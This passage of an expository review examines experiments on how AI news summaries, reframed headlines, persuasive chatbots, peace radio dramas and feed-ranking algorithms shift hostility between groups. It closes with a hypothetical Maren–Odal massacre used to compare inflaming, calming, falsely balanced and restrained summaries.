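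Everything in the summaries was also in the results, so participants had the same facts with or without a summary. The two answers about the market fight differ in a similar way.

Participants then used six-point scales to report their attitude toward the practice, their intention to do it themselves and their views on restricting it. The table shows how far each summary moved their answers toward its position, compared with no summary.

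| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

Each shift in attitude was about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about a tenth of the other participants. People who read opposite summaries of the same results ended up about half a standard deviation apart.

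The differences between the two columns were not statistically significant, so they don't establish that the summaries of harms had a stronger effect. Participants did rate the summaries of harms as more useful. A company that trained its system on such ratings could end up with more alarming summaries, whether or not they persuaded anyone.

Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but position had no significant effect on intentions or policy views. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. People who trusted AI more also tended to shift more, though on different measures for the two kinds of summary. The researchers asked about knowledge and trust after showing the page, so the page may have affected those answers.

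These results may apply best to readers far from a conflict. Someone who has never heard of the Marens is like a participant who knew little about raw milk, but an Odal whose cousin died at the market has loyalties and memories of a kind that few people have about sweeteners. Participants also couldn't click on the search results, so they couldn't check the summary against a full article.

### Slant without instructions

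Xu and colleagues told the model to take a side, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's usual summaries also shift opinions. Their 1,912 American participants read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 demanding courses on the history of ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher or to adopt liberal or conservative views. All the GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate.

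Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the average was 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia's summaries, 3.57 for GPT-4o's default summaries, 3.67 for its deliberately liberal ones and 3.36 for its conservative ones. The default summaries' effect relative to Wikipedia was small (0.14 SD), about half that of the liberal ones. Wikipedia's summaries could also have moved readers, so they may not be a neutral baseline.

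The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, but the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. If a summary that favored the Marens worked like the conservative version, it would harden Maren opinion without persuading any Odals.

One of the two events concerned ethnic minorities, but the researchers asked readers about using school and university courses to promote social justice, not about their feelings toward minorities. They also found that GPT-4o tended to frame other events, including anti-Black race riots, in a liberal way, but did not test how readers responded to those summaries.

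Readers may also remember AI summaries well. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people recalled more facts from AI summaries of history than from expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. This is useful if a summary includes a fair selection of facts, but if it names only the dead Maren, readers may remember only his death.

### Milder words and different frames

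Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether AI could make partisan news more acceptable to the other side. They took ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, choosing those that conservatives had trusted least in an earlier test. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote them in two ways.

For the first experiment, the model replaced emotive words with milder ones. In a headline that called an order by President Trump an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act and a "license to discriminate", it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". For the second experiment, the model could restructure sentences and was told to suit a conservative style of communication. It wrote that the order was "viewed as permitting discrimination", and in the subheading it separated the order's stated aim of simpler hiring rules from its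 possible effect.

Each experiment had 176 conservative participants, who saw some headlines in their original version and others in the new one. The table shows how the new versions changed the participants' ratings.

| | Milder words | Different frame |
|---|---|---|
| Headline is trustworthy (1–7) | +0.05 | +0.37 |
| Headline tells the whole story (1–7) | −0.01 | +0.15 |
| Biased against conservatives (0–6) | −0.09 | −0.34 |

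None of the changes in the first column is statistically significant. The difference in trust between milder words and the different frame is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error for milder words reaches only 0.17, while the margin for the different frame starts at 0.26.

The second experiment also included 172 liberals, who might have disliked a weaker version of a headline that favored their side. They trusted the reframed headlines slightly more (0.16 points) and rated them no worse on any measure. Across both parties, reframing made people 0.19 points more open to considering the article's view. Reframing had the largest effect on people who distrusted the media.

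For partisan news, then, the frame of an argument seems to matter more than the strength of individual words. A headline that calls Trump's order a "permission to discriminate" still makes the same accusation against him. If the market story said "wounded" instead of "stabbed", it would still present the Odal youths as just as guilty, whereas adding "police said" would change the frame.

But the second rewrite changed vocabulary, sentence structure and attribution together, so we can't tell which mattered. It may also have changed the meaning. When other conservatives compared the original and reframed headlines, they thought a factual claim had changed in 38% of cases, compared with 24% for the rewrite with milder words. The effects held after the researchers adjusted for how similar people found the meanings of each pair. Still, "viewed as permitting discrimination" is a weaker claim than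 the original, and readers can reasonably find a weaker claim easier to trust.

Readers can also trust a headline without agreeing with it or liking the people who wrote it. An Odal, for example, could find a reframed Maren headline fairer and still dislike Marens as much as before. Feroz and Kunst did not measure changes in belief or in feelings toward the other party.

A smaller experiment tried to separate the effects of tone and framing. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave 180 Americans AI-rewritten political news that was neutral or extreme in tone and balanced or one-sided in framing. The paper's abstract reports that an extreme tone made readers more upset and less trusting, but its introduction says that tone had little effect and framing mattered more. With 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss modest effects.

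### Models that overestimate their own rewrites

Feroz and Kunst also asked o3-mini to predict the results. They gave it each participant's profile, including age, gender, race and trust in the media, and had it rate the headlines as that person. It predicted that milder words would raise conservatives' trust by 0.27 points, but the actual change was close to zero. It also predicted that the reframed headlines would lower perceived bias by 0.96 points, nearly three times the actual drop. Its prediction for the change in trust was closer (0.54 points, compared with an actual 0.37).

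Five other OpenAI models also predicted that milder words would work. For the reframed headlines, three of the six models predicted a backlash among liberals that did not happen. GPT-5, the newest model tested, was no more accurate than the older ones and made some of the largest errors. Companies have since released stronger models, but better general ability did not improve predictions in this comparison.

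Asking people to compare two versions can also mislead. Conservatives who saw the original headlines beside versions with milder words rated the milder versions slightly less biased (59.4 out of 100, compared with 63.1). In the experiment, where each person saw only one version of a headline, the difference was not significant. Users of an assistant also see only one version, so a developer who relies on comparisons could approve a change that makes no difference to users.

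### Why slurs can matter when milder synonyms do not

Enock and Over found that animal names increased support for harming a political party. This is compatible with the finding that milder words had no detectable effect, because the two changes are very different. "They are snakes" adds a judgment about the party's character, so a slur can be part of the frame. Replacing "attack" with "criticism" keeps the writer's judgment and expresses it less strongly.

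The slurs were also a stronger treatment, because they appeared in most of the quotes about a party, while the AI model could make at most two changes per sentence and had to keep the replacements emotive. Participants had no prior opinion of the fictional parties, whereas American conservatives already had firm views on Trump. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and a reader might distrust a headline that calls the Odals rats but still become more willing to see them harmed.

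An assistant that softens every strong adjective in a report may therefore have little effect on readers, but this does not show that removing slurs would also have little effect.

### Conversations about refugees and assassinations

In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026), people in the United Kingdom and Kenya talked with a chatbot designed to make them more supportive of refugees, a group that often faces hostility. In the most effective version, they imagined having to flee their home and described their thoughts at each stage. Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, this version raised support for helping refugees by 9.7 points out of 100 in the UK and 12.6 in Kenya. Participants' views of refugees, such as how warm and trustworthy they seemed, did not change significantly in either country.

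Unlike most treatments in the 2024 megastudy, the conversation made people more willing to help a group without making them think better of it. A test of news summaries could therefore miss a change in what readers want done if it measured only their warmth toward a group.

Another version of the chatbot answered people's concerns with facts and statistics, which is closer to what a news assistant does. It raised support by 1.1 points in the UK, which was not statistically significant, and by 6.9 points in Kenya, where it did not do significantly better than a written flyer of facts.

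For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,042 adults who suspected a conspiracy behind the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when the news was only days old. On a 100-point scale, a conversation with an AI system that argued against the theory reduced belief in it by 7.5 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. A list of the known facts, which is more like a news summary, reduced belief by only about one point more than the unrelated conversation.

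The researchers also asked about support for political violence, which averaged 10 to 12 out of 100 in every group. The conversation made no difference, but averages that low had little room to fall.

An earlier experiment was run after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump, when very little was known about the gunman. Discussing conspiracy theories about the attack with an AI system still reduced belief in them by 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. The system relied less on evidence than it does with older conspiracy theories and more on advising caution while the facts were unclear.

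### How long the effects last

The experiments on search summaries, history summaries and rewritten headlines measured opinions in the same session and reported no follow-up, so we don't know whether those effects last a day.

The conversations provide some evidence, although they were longer than a summary and designed to persuade. In a third experiment, also in the UK, Bashardoust and colleagues found that imagining life as a refugee immediately raised support for helping refugees by 7.7 points. Two weeks later the increase was 5.9 points but not statistically significant, so the effect may have lasted or mostly disappeared.

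Costello and colleagues followed up after one to two months and asked about new events instead of the original theory. People who had discussed the attempt on Trump's life were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. People who had discussed Kirk's assassination were just as suspicious as others about a later attack on a church in Michigan, though they scored 3.3 points lower on belief in conspiracy theories in general.

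Someone who gets news from an assistant may read its summaries every week for years. Small effects on attitudes could add up if the summaries lean the same way, or they could fade between readings. None of the experiments reviewed here tested this by showing people AI summaries repeatedly over weeks.

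## Broadcasts and feeds designed to reduce hostility

Most of the experiments on AI summaries lasted minutes. Researchers have tested radio programs and redesigned social media feeds for much longer, in two cases for a year. These trials are the best evidence on whether material designed to reduce hostility works in ordinary life. The radio trials took place in Rwanda and Congo, among people who had lived through war or mass killing. Nearly all the feed trials involved American Democrats and Republicans.

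### A reconciliation drama in Rwanda

Ten years after RTLM encouraged its listeners to kill, the nongovernmental organization LaBenevolencija produced a Rwandan radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"). It follows two fictional villages that stand for Hutus and Tutsis, because censors would not have allowed the program to name the groups. Land runs short, the government favors one village, and attackers strike the richer one. A young couple from opposite villages start a youth coalition for peace, defying leaders who want war. Other characters explain the program's lessons, for example that mass violence grows out of small acts and that bystanders share responsibility for it.

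Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the drama in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear *Musekeweya* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Once a month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group and shared drinks with the listeners. Because both groups listened in the same social setting, differences between them at the end should come from the programs.

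The drama did not persuade listeners of its lessons. Their average agreement that bystanders share responsibility was 3.11 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.21 in the health groups. In discussions, they were more likely to blame violence on "evil people" (17.4% versus 4.9%), although the drama taught that ordinary people can become violent. Participants could compare the script with their own experience. One recalled that the violence fell on them "like a sudden rain", whereas the drama taught that it builds up gradually.

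The drama had more effect on perceived social norms, meaning what listeners thought people do or should do. Someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own region, religion or ethnic group would have had about a 40% chance after a year of the drama, though listeners were no more likely to believe that intermarriage brings peace. Listeners were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and that trusting others is not naive.

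Behavior changed too. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a stereo and tapes of the program, and suggested that people decide together how to share them. In the health groups, someone typically proposed giving the stereo to the local authority and the others agreed. People in the six reconciliation groups argued, raising seven dissenting opinions in total, compared with one across the six health groups. This dissent matters in Rwanda because, as Straus describes, local officials had recruited many of the killers, though objecting to an official's control of a stereo is much easier than refusing to join a raid.

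The behavioral result comes from six pairs of communities and a single conversation in each community. The contrast between norms and beliefs also depends on how Paluck classified the questions. She counted advice to one's children about marriage as a norm, but it could equally be read as a personal intention. A safer conclusion is that the drama changed what people were prepared to say and do more than it changed their explanations of violence. Paluck did not measure violence, and the genocide had ended a decade earlier.

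The result fits the Pittsburgh experiment, in which news about local voters changed public donations but not private ones. In both cases, behavior changed when people learned something about what others would accept. Paluck suggests that listening in a group was important because each person also saw how the neighbors reacted. Silva, Bothen and colleagues, in *Mass Media, Behaviour Change & Peacebuilding*, describe a Mexican radio series on violence against women that made listeners more likely to sign a petition, but only if they heard it in a group.

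### A talk show that made listeners less tolerant

Paluck then ran a larger trial in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where violence was ongoing. Every region in the study received a soap opera about conflict and cooperation. A randomly chosen half also received a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss these subjects and consider other groups' views. *Is it better not to talk?* (2010) reports that after a year, people in the talk show regions discussed more, but were also less tolerant, more mindful of grievances and less likely to help community members they disliked, for example by donating salt.

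A conference summary quoted by the economist Blattman also reported that discussion strengthened the belief that violence is useful in politics. This claim isn't in the published abstract, so it is less well supported than the finding on help. Silva and colleagues write that the soap opera alone made listeners more hostile to groups they disliked. But Paluck randomized only the talk show, so the trial is less reliable evidence for the soap opera's effect than for the talk show's.

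The talk show may have failed for the same reason the Rwandan drama succeeded. Discussion shows listeners what other people think, and if those people are angry, listeners learn that anger is acceptable. Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. A feed that promotes long comment threads about the market fight could have this effect if most commenters are angry Marens, even if the threads were selected to encourage dialogue.

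Another experiment in eastern Congo had more hopeful but mixed results. *Do Mass Media Interventions Effectively Promote Peace in Contexts of Ongoing Violence?* (2015) reports that, among 1,522 people in two provinces, those reminded of a peace-promoting radio drama were more likely to see several groups as victims of the conflict and less likely to see only their own group that way. Because the reminder came just before the survey, this result shows what the drama could bring to mind, but much less about how people behaved on other days.

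### Messages to rebel fighters

The best evidence that a broadcast can reduce killing comes from radio messages that encouraged fighters to surrender, rather than trying to make groups like each other. Radio stations aimed these messages at the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in northern Uganda and spread across central Africa. The messages told fighters how to surrender safely, what they would gain economically by leaving, and which relatives wanted them home. Silva and colleagues cite a study that used natural variation in radio signals from 2008 to 2015, much as Yanagizawa-Drott did in Rwanda. Areas that received the messages had fewer deaths and fewer attacks on civilians, but also more looting of food, an unintended side effect.

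These messages worked partly by changing what a fighter expected to happen if he put down his gun. He could act on that even if his opinion of his victims had not improved. For an AI assistant, the equivalent would be answering accurately when a fighter asks whether the army shoots people who surrender, rather than describing the battle in softer terms.

### How bridging-based ranking works

A feed has no script, so its designers can only choose which posts people see. Bridging-based ranking favors posts that both sides like. Suppose the Marens and Odals are equally numerous and a platform must rank two posts about the market fight.

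| | Marens who like it | Odals who like it | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 95% | 15% | 55% | 14% |
| Post B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The average is the chance that a randomly chosen user likes the post, and ranking by it puts post A first. The product is the chance that a randomly chosen Maren and a randomly chosen Odal both like the post, and ranking by it puts post B first. If the Marens outnumbered the Odals by four to one, post A's lead on the overall average would grow to 79% against 50%, but the product would not change, because it gives both groups equal weight regardless of their size.

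Multiplying the two percentages can still favor a post that one group likes much more than the other. A post liked by 90% of Marens and 30% of Odals has a product of 27% and would beat post B. A stricter rule scores each post by the lower of its two percentages, which gives that post 30% and post B 50%. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes that X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to posts, relies on the same basic idea, and that Meta once used it to rank comments.

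A post that both sides approve of can still be false or harmful. Marens and Odals might both like a post that blames a smaller third group for the fight. Bridging can also give a low rank to news that people need. If 90% of Odals and 10% of Marens like an accurate report on the three dead Odals, multiplying the two rates gives it a score of only 9%. Levy and colleagues found that people avoid reports about the other side's victims, so this problem is probably common in a war.

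### From Meta's null results to a trial on X

The first large trials of altered feeds found no effect on polarization. Around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. As Stray and colleagues recount, different trials reduced reshared posts, showed people less from sources that shared their politics, removed political advertisements, or restored chronological feeds. None changed how people felt about the other party. But the trials did not select posts by how hostile they were, so a chronological feed could still contain a lot of abuse, and sources from the other party could be as insulting as those from a person's own.

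*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025, reports an experiment on X that directly targeted hostile posts. The experiment counted a political post as hostile if software detected at least four of eight kinds of content in it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) give the details in an earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

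The 1,256 participants used X through a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. Their feeds were normal for the first three days. In one experiment, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched the participants' own politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

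| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party afterward (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The changes in warmth are statistically significant but imprecise. The confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 4.1 points for participants who saw fewer hostile posts, and from −0.2 to −4.8 for those who saw more. The changes in anger had disappeared by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it unlikely that many guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

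A modest increase in hostile posts cooled people's feelings about as much as removing nearly all such posts warmed them. This is consistent with hostility being easier to raise than to lower, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that. The researchers also chose added posts that agreed with each participant, so these differed from the posts they removed.

The trial is better evidence for Amnesty International's argument about amplification than the studies of internet outages are, because participants kept their accounts and only their feeds changed. It shows that ranking can affect hostility, but not that X's usual ranking did so, since the control group received that ranking. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts as a whole drew more than other posts.

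### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects last. Researchers randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to feeds altered by one of five algorithms, for up to six months from September 2024 to February 2025. The table gives each algorithm's effect in standard deviations (SDs) compared with normal feeds.

| | Affective polarization | Support for partisan violence |
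|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.006 |
| Move constructive posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042 (significant) | +0.014 |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.030 |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties would value | −0.011 | +0.021 |
| Add news from 95 outlets | −0.044 (significant) | +0.036 |
| All five algorithms together | −0.027 (significant) | +0.020 |

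The overall reduction in polarization is tiny, about 0.03 SD. It includes a 1.5-point fall in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, which is statistically significant only by a looser standard than usual. Stray and colleagues compare this fall with the 2.1 points from the X trial, but the measures differ. The X trial measured only warmth toward the other party, whereas the 1.5 points also include cooling toward one's own party, which accounted for about half of the change in the longer trial.

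None of the effects on support for violence is significant, and the overall estimate is a slight increase. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.015 SD to a rise of about 0.055 SD, so the algorithms could have reduced support for violence by at most a very small amount, compared with about 0.14 SD for the best treatment in the 2024 megastudy. The algorithms also had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, measured by asking participants how hard they found it to see things from that party's point of view and whether doing so was important.

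The algorithm that used the bridging rule had the smallest effect on polarization. It replaced political posts with others that GPT-4o-mini, a language model, predicted both an average Democrat and an average Republican would find valuable, interesting and engaging. It favored posts that scored well even with the party predicted to like them less. The team did not systematically check these predictions against real people's reactions. Other OpenAI models incorrectly predicted how readers would respond to rewritten headlines, so some of the chosen posts may not have appealed to both sides. The trial is therefore a weak test of bridging and offers little direct support for it.

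The two algorithms that moved constructive posts up scored each post's language for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, regardless of who liked the post. Only the algorithm that also moved insults and outrage down had a clear effect, but the two algorithms' results are too close to establish that moving this content down made the difference.

Adding news is the change closest to what an AI news intermediary does. The algorithm picked stories on subjects that a participant already followed, a quarter of them from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. Nobody rewrote the stories to make them calmer. Participants became slightly less polarized but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They also reported a slightly worse experience on the three platforms (by 0.07 SD), perhaps because the news was unpleasant or contradicted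 their beliefs.

Stray and colleagues argue that platforms can reduce polarization without losing engagement. They report that participants spent 0.32 minutes more a day on X and 0.37 minutes less on Facebook. These figures may be wrong, because they nearly match the supplement's figures for the two language-scoring algorithms alone, while the separate results for all five algorithms average only about 0.13 minutes more on X. The bridging rule cut time on X by half a minute a day, from an average of about three minutes. Participants used the three sites on a computer for less than nine minutes a day in total, so the effect on a platform's revenue depends mostly on phone use, and the extension could not change feeds on phones.

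Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though those with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than those with normal ones. The trial's main advantage over other attempts to reduce polarization is its length, and a platform can keep a new algorithm running. One-off treatments such as a video or a conversation narrow the gap between ratings of the two parties by 5.4 points on average, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, but there are serious doubts about how long this lasts.

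### How many people it takes to detect a small effect

An effect of 0.03 SD is hard to see in a trial of ordinary size. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If *d* is the size of the effect in SDs, the number of people needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*², or about 15.7 / *d*².

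The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *d* = 0.03, *d*² is 0.0009, so the study needs about 17,400 people in each group, or nearly 35,000 in total. Detecting an effect of half an SD, like that of the animal names in the first British study, takes only 63 people in each group. Because the formula divides by *d*², detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

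Stray and colleagues needed fewer participants because they compared each person's answers before and after the change, which removes much of the variation between people. They also combined five algorithms into one comparison. Neither method would help much in a trial that tested a single new feed and surveyed people only once.

Violence itself is far harder to study in a trial. Suppose one person in 10,000 commits an attack in a given year and a new feed reduces this by a tenth. A trial would need about 15 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A large platform has that many users, but it would also need to know which of them had attacked someone. For most conflicts, the realistic alternative is a natural experiment, in which a feed changes in some towns earlier than in others and researchers compare the towns' police records.

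### Feeds built on Bluesky

Researchers on the Meta trials needed the company's cooperation, while those on the X and three-platform trials used a browser extension to alter feeds from outside. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets anyone build a feed. Northwestern University (2026) describes a trial in which researchers built three Bluesky feeds and assigned 2,000 American partisans to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do. Another showed posts in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less weight to users with extreme political views.

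The engagement-based feed amplified hostile content, especially after the election. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that it contained up to 79% more moral outrage than the chronological feed. It also left people with a less accurate idea of what other users considered acceptable in political discussion. Unexpectedly, people underestimated how tolerant other users were of toxic posts.

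The diversified feed improved people's understanding of these norms but did not significantly change their animosity toward the other party. They enjoyed the platform at least as much as before. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.2 SD, nearly seven times the overall effect of 0.03 SD in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The trial would probably have missed an effect that small, so the two results don't conflict.

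As in Rwanda, perceived norms changed without a clear change in personal feelings. But correcting people's beliefs about others helps only if the truth is reassuring. In the Bluesky trial, other users actually tolerated more toxicity than people had thought. In a town where most Marens really do approve of driving out the Odals, a feed that showed this accurately could make the shy ones bolder.

Ordinary users may soon have access to feeds of this kind. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source software that would let people on Bluesky choose or create them. The software could also make longer trials possible.

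### From American partisans to groups at war

The trials on American partisans give good reason to think that ranking can change feelings toward another group, but that the change will usually be small when only one person's feed changes. They provide no estimate that a developer could apply to a war, where the most important outcomes are support for violence and violence itself. The trials either did not measure these outcomes or found no change in them.

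The effects may be larger in a war. American participants began with so little support for violence that it could hardly fall, while many people in a war openly support killing. Hostile posts may also be more extreme and numerous. In Russia, social media increased hate crimes only in cities with strong nationalist feeling, which suggests that the same change in a feed could matter more where hatred is already common.

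There are also reasons to expect smaller effects. Rwandan listeners rejected lessons that did not match their own experience, and an Odal whose cousin died at the market will not judge Marens mainly by a feed. Soldiers and militia members also act on orders, for pay or out of fear. The messages to the Lord's Resistance Army addressed some of those motives, but no feed in the American trials did.

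A change that helps a little in one country could still do harm in another. Neither of the large feed trials increased animosity overall, but the Congolese talk show, which was well intended and based on a sensible theory, made listeners less willing to help people they disliked. Moving hostile posts down could also hide a true warning. A classifier might label "Odal fighters are coming up the north road" as an attempt to spread fear, and a family that doesn't see the post in time could die.

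Some of the tools may not work outside the settings where they were tested. Bridging needs people from both sides on the same platform, and enough information to tell which side they belong to. In a war, the two groups may use different apps and languages, and a list of who belongs to which group would be dangerous if an armed group obtained it. The software that scored posts for insults and compassion in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was trained on human ratings of comments from sites including Reddit, Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Software trained on such comments may not recognize an Odal slur, or may mistake a mourner's anger for abuse.

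A few results come from places closer to war than the United States. Silva and colleagues report that people in Colombia who watched short videos of former FARC rebels talking about their daily lives and their wish to rejoin society still saw ex-combatants as more human three months later. Most experiments on feelings toward groups have a shorter follow-up. But the rebels in the videos had already laid down their weapons, so viewers had less to fear from sympathizing with them than a Maren would from trusting Odals who were still armed.

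## Calmer summaries and accurate ones

An assistant that summarizes a killing has to write new text, unlike a feed, and its developer could instruct it to write gently. The question of whether the developer should do so is a new version of the argument over peace journalism.

Suppose the conflict between the Marens and the Odals has worsened since the market fight. On Tuesday someone kills a Maren farmer near Hesk, an Odal village, and police have no suspect. On Thursday night a Maren militia called the River Guard enters Hesk and kills eleven villagers, according to survivors and a doctor who examined the bodies. The militia's commander says villagers fired first, which the survivors deny. On Friday a Maren politician tells a rally that the Odals are "vermin", and clergy from both groups appeal for calm.

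### Four summaries of one attack

An assistant could summarize these reports in at least four ways.

- Inflaming: "Maren butchers slaughtered eleven innocent Odals in a night of savagery in Hesk. Now the Marens are calling their victims vermin."
- Calming: "Clergy from both communities have appealed for calm after a difficult week near Hesk. Recent events and a politician's remarks have raised tensions in the area."
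- Falsely balanced: "Marens and Odals have traded deadly attacks near Hesk, leaving twelve people dead. Each side blames the other, and both have used harsh language."
- Restrained: "A Maren militia, the River Guard, killed eleven Odal villagers in Hesk on Thursday night, according to survivors and a doctor who examined the bodies. The militia's commander says villagers fired first, which survivors deny. An unknown attacker killed a Maren farmer nearby on Tuesday. A Maren politician has since called the Odals 'vermin', and clergy from both groups have appealed for calm."

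| | Inflaming | Calming | Falsely balanced | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker in Hesk | "Maren butchers" | Missing | Both groups | A named militia |
| The dead | Eleven Odals | Missing | Twelve, groups not given | Eleven Odals, one Maren |
| Source of the account | Missing | Missing | Missing | Survivors and a doctor |
| Commander's version | Missing | Missing | "Each side blames the other" | Given, with the denial |
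| Tuesday's killing | Missing | Missing | An Odal attack | Given, killer unknown |
| "Vermin" | From "the Marens" | "Remarks" | "Harsh language" from both | From one politician |
| Writer's own emotive words | "Butchers", "slaughtered", "savagery" | None | None | None |

The inflaming summary gives the right number of dead, but it blames a whole people for what one militia did and one politician said. The calming summary contains no false statement, but it leaves out that people died. The falsely balanced summary sounds neutral but contains two factual errors. The word "traded" presents an unsolved killing as an Odal attack, and no source reported harsh language from any Odal.

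The restrained summary is more than twice as long as any other. But its first two sentences could be shortened to "A Maren militia killed eleven Odal villagers in Hesk on Thursday, according to survivors and a doctor. Its commander says villagers fired first, which survivors deny." That is 26 words, the same length as the calming summary, so lack of space doesn't explain why the calming summary leaves out the attack.

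### The case for softening

Aid agencies learned decades ago that well-meant projects can make a conflict worse. In response, many adopted a principle called conflict sensitivity, which Kryshtal describes. Under this principle, an agency should work out before acting in a fragile place whether the action will deepen divisions between groups or weaken the connections across them. The United Nations and more than 35 humanitarian organizations have made this an operational standard. A company whose assistant answers both Marens and Odals could reasonably hold itself to the same standard.

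Samuel Peleg, an Israeli professor of political communication, defends peace journalism in *The peace journalism controversy*. He argues that onlookers often determine how a fight ends, and that journalists bring those onlookers in. If journalists pass on an inciter's message without discretion, he thinks, they help to inflame the conflict. An assistant that repeats "vermin" to a million people who missed the rally helps the politician reach them.

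Softer summaries might also keep some people reading. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that negative reporting lowers people's well-being and turns many away from the news. But the browsers they tested made 78% of highly engaging articles less engaging, and people may ignore dull summaries too.

These are good reasons to leave out "butchers" and "savagery", but much weaker reasons to leave out the militia. An aid agency can't judge how its work will affect a conflict unless it knows who is attacking whom. A voter needs the same information to decide whether the politician should keep his seat.

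### Objections and replies

Loyn would object to the calming summary opening with the clergy's appeal, which may matter as little to the River Guard as the 1991 peace plan did to leaders in the Balkans. He also thinks journalists already report too little about conflicts before the worst violence. An assistant that played down Thursday's attack would add to that failure.

One of Hanitzsch's objections seems to count against the restrained summary as well. He writes that we are in trouble when the journalist identifies the victim and the perpetrator, or decides whether a genocide is taking place. Part of the answer is that the summary attributes its account of the killings to survivors and a doctor, and doesn't call anyone evil. But it still puts their account before the commander's, which is a judgment about whom to believe. A doctor who has seen the bodies is better placed than the commander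 to know how many people died, though not necessarily who fired first.

Xia and colleagues raise a problem that applies particularly to AI. A journalist's tone can convey how important and urgent an event is, and some people argue that it also makes the journalist's bias easier to see. Suppose a Maren newspaper publishes an angry article that spends nine paragraphs on the farmer and mentions Hesk in the tenth. A reader can tell whose side it is on. A calm summary with the same proportions would be just as one-sided, but without the anger that might have warned the reader. Naming the newspaper and its loyalties would restore some of that warning.

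Defenders of peace journalism reply that they never asked for vagueness, and neither Lynch nor Peleg could easily defend the calming summary. Lynch says that reporters' duty to be truthful is not in dispute, and that they should report the facts they encounter as accurately and fully as they can. Peleg writes that peace journalism "abhors censorship".

Lynch would probably criticize the restrained summary for a different reason, which is that the only background it gives is another killing. He and McGoldrick warn that when a report contains only violent acts, revenge looks like the only explanation and more violence like the only remedy. If the sources also describe a two-year dispute over grazing land, a longer answer should include it. Loyn also wants fuller context and would presumably agree.

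The remaining disagreement is about journalism's purpose. Peleg thinks preventing conflict is everyone's job, including the journalist's. Loyn answers that it is not the journalist's job, and that journalists should give people the material they need to make peace themselves. Developers could accept either view and still write the same two sentences about Hesk, but their choice would matter when a true fact seemed likely to cause harm.

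### When calm costs accuracy

The browser audit shows no sign of a trade-off between calm and accuracy, though three browsers are too few to establish a pattern. Edge toned down anger most often, and on average the source articles supported 88.3% of the sentences in its summaries. The average was 76.6% for Chrome, which ranked second in toning down anger, and 83.4% for Comet, which did so least often.

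They also can't rule one out, because the audit checked only the sentences that a summary contained. The calming summary of Hesk would score 100% by that measure. To find out whether softening makes summaries less accurate, researchers would also have to list the important facts in each article and count how many appear in its summary.

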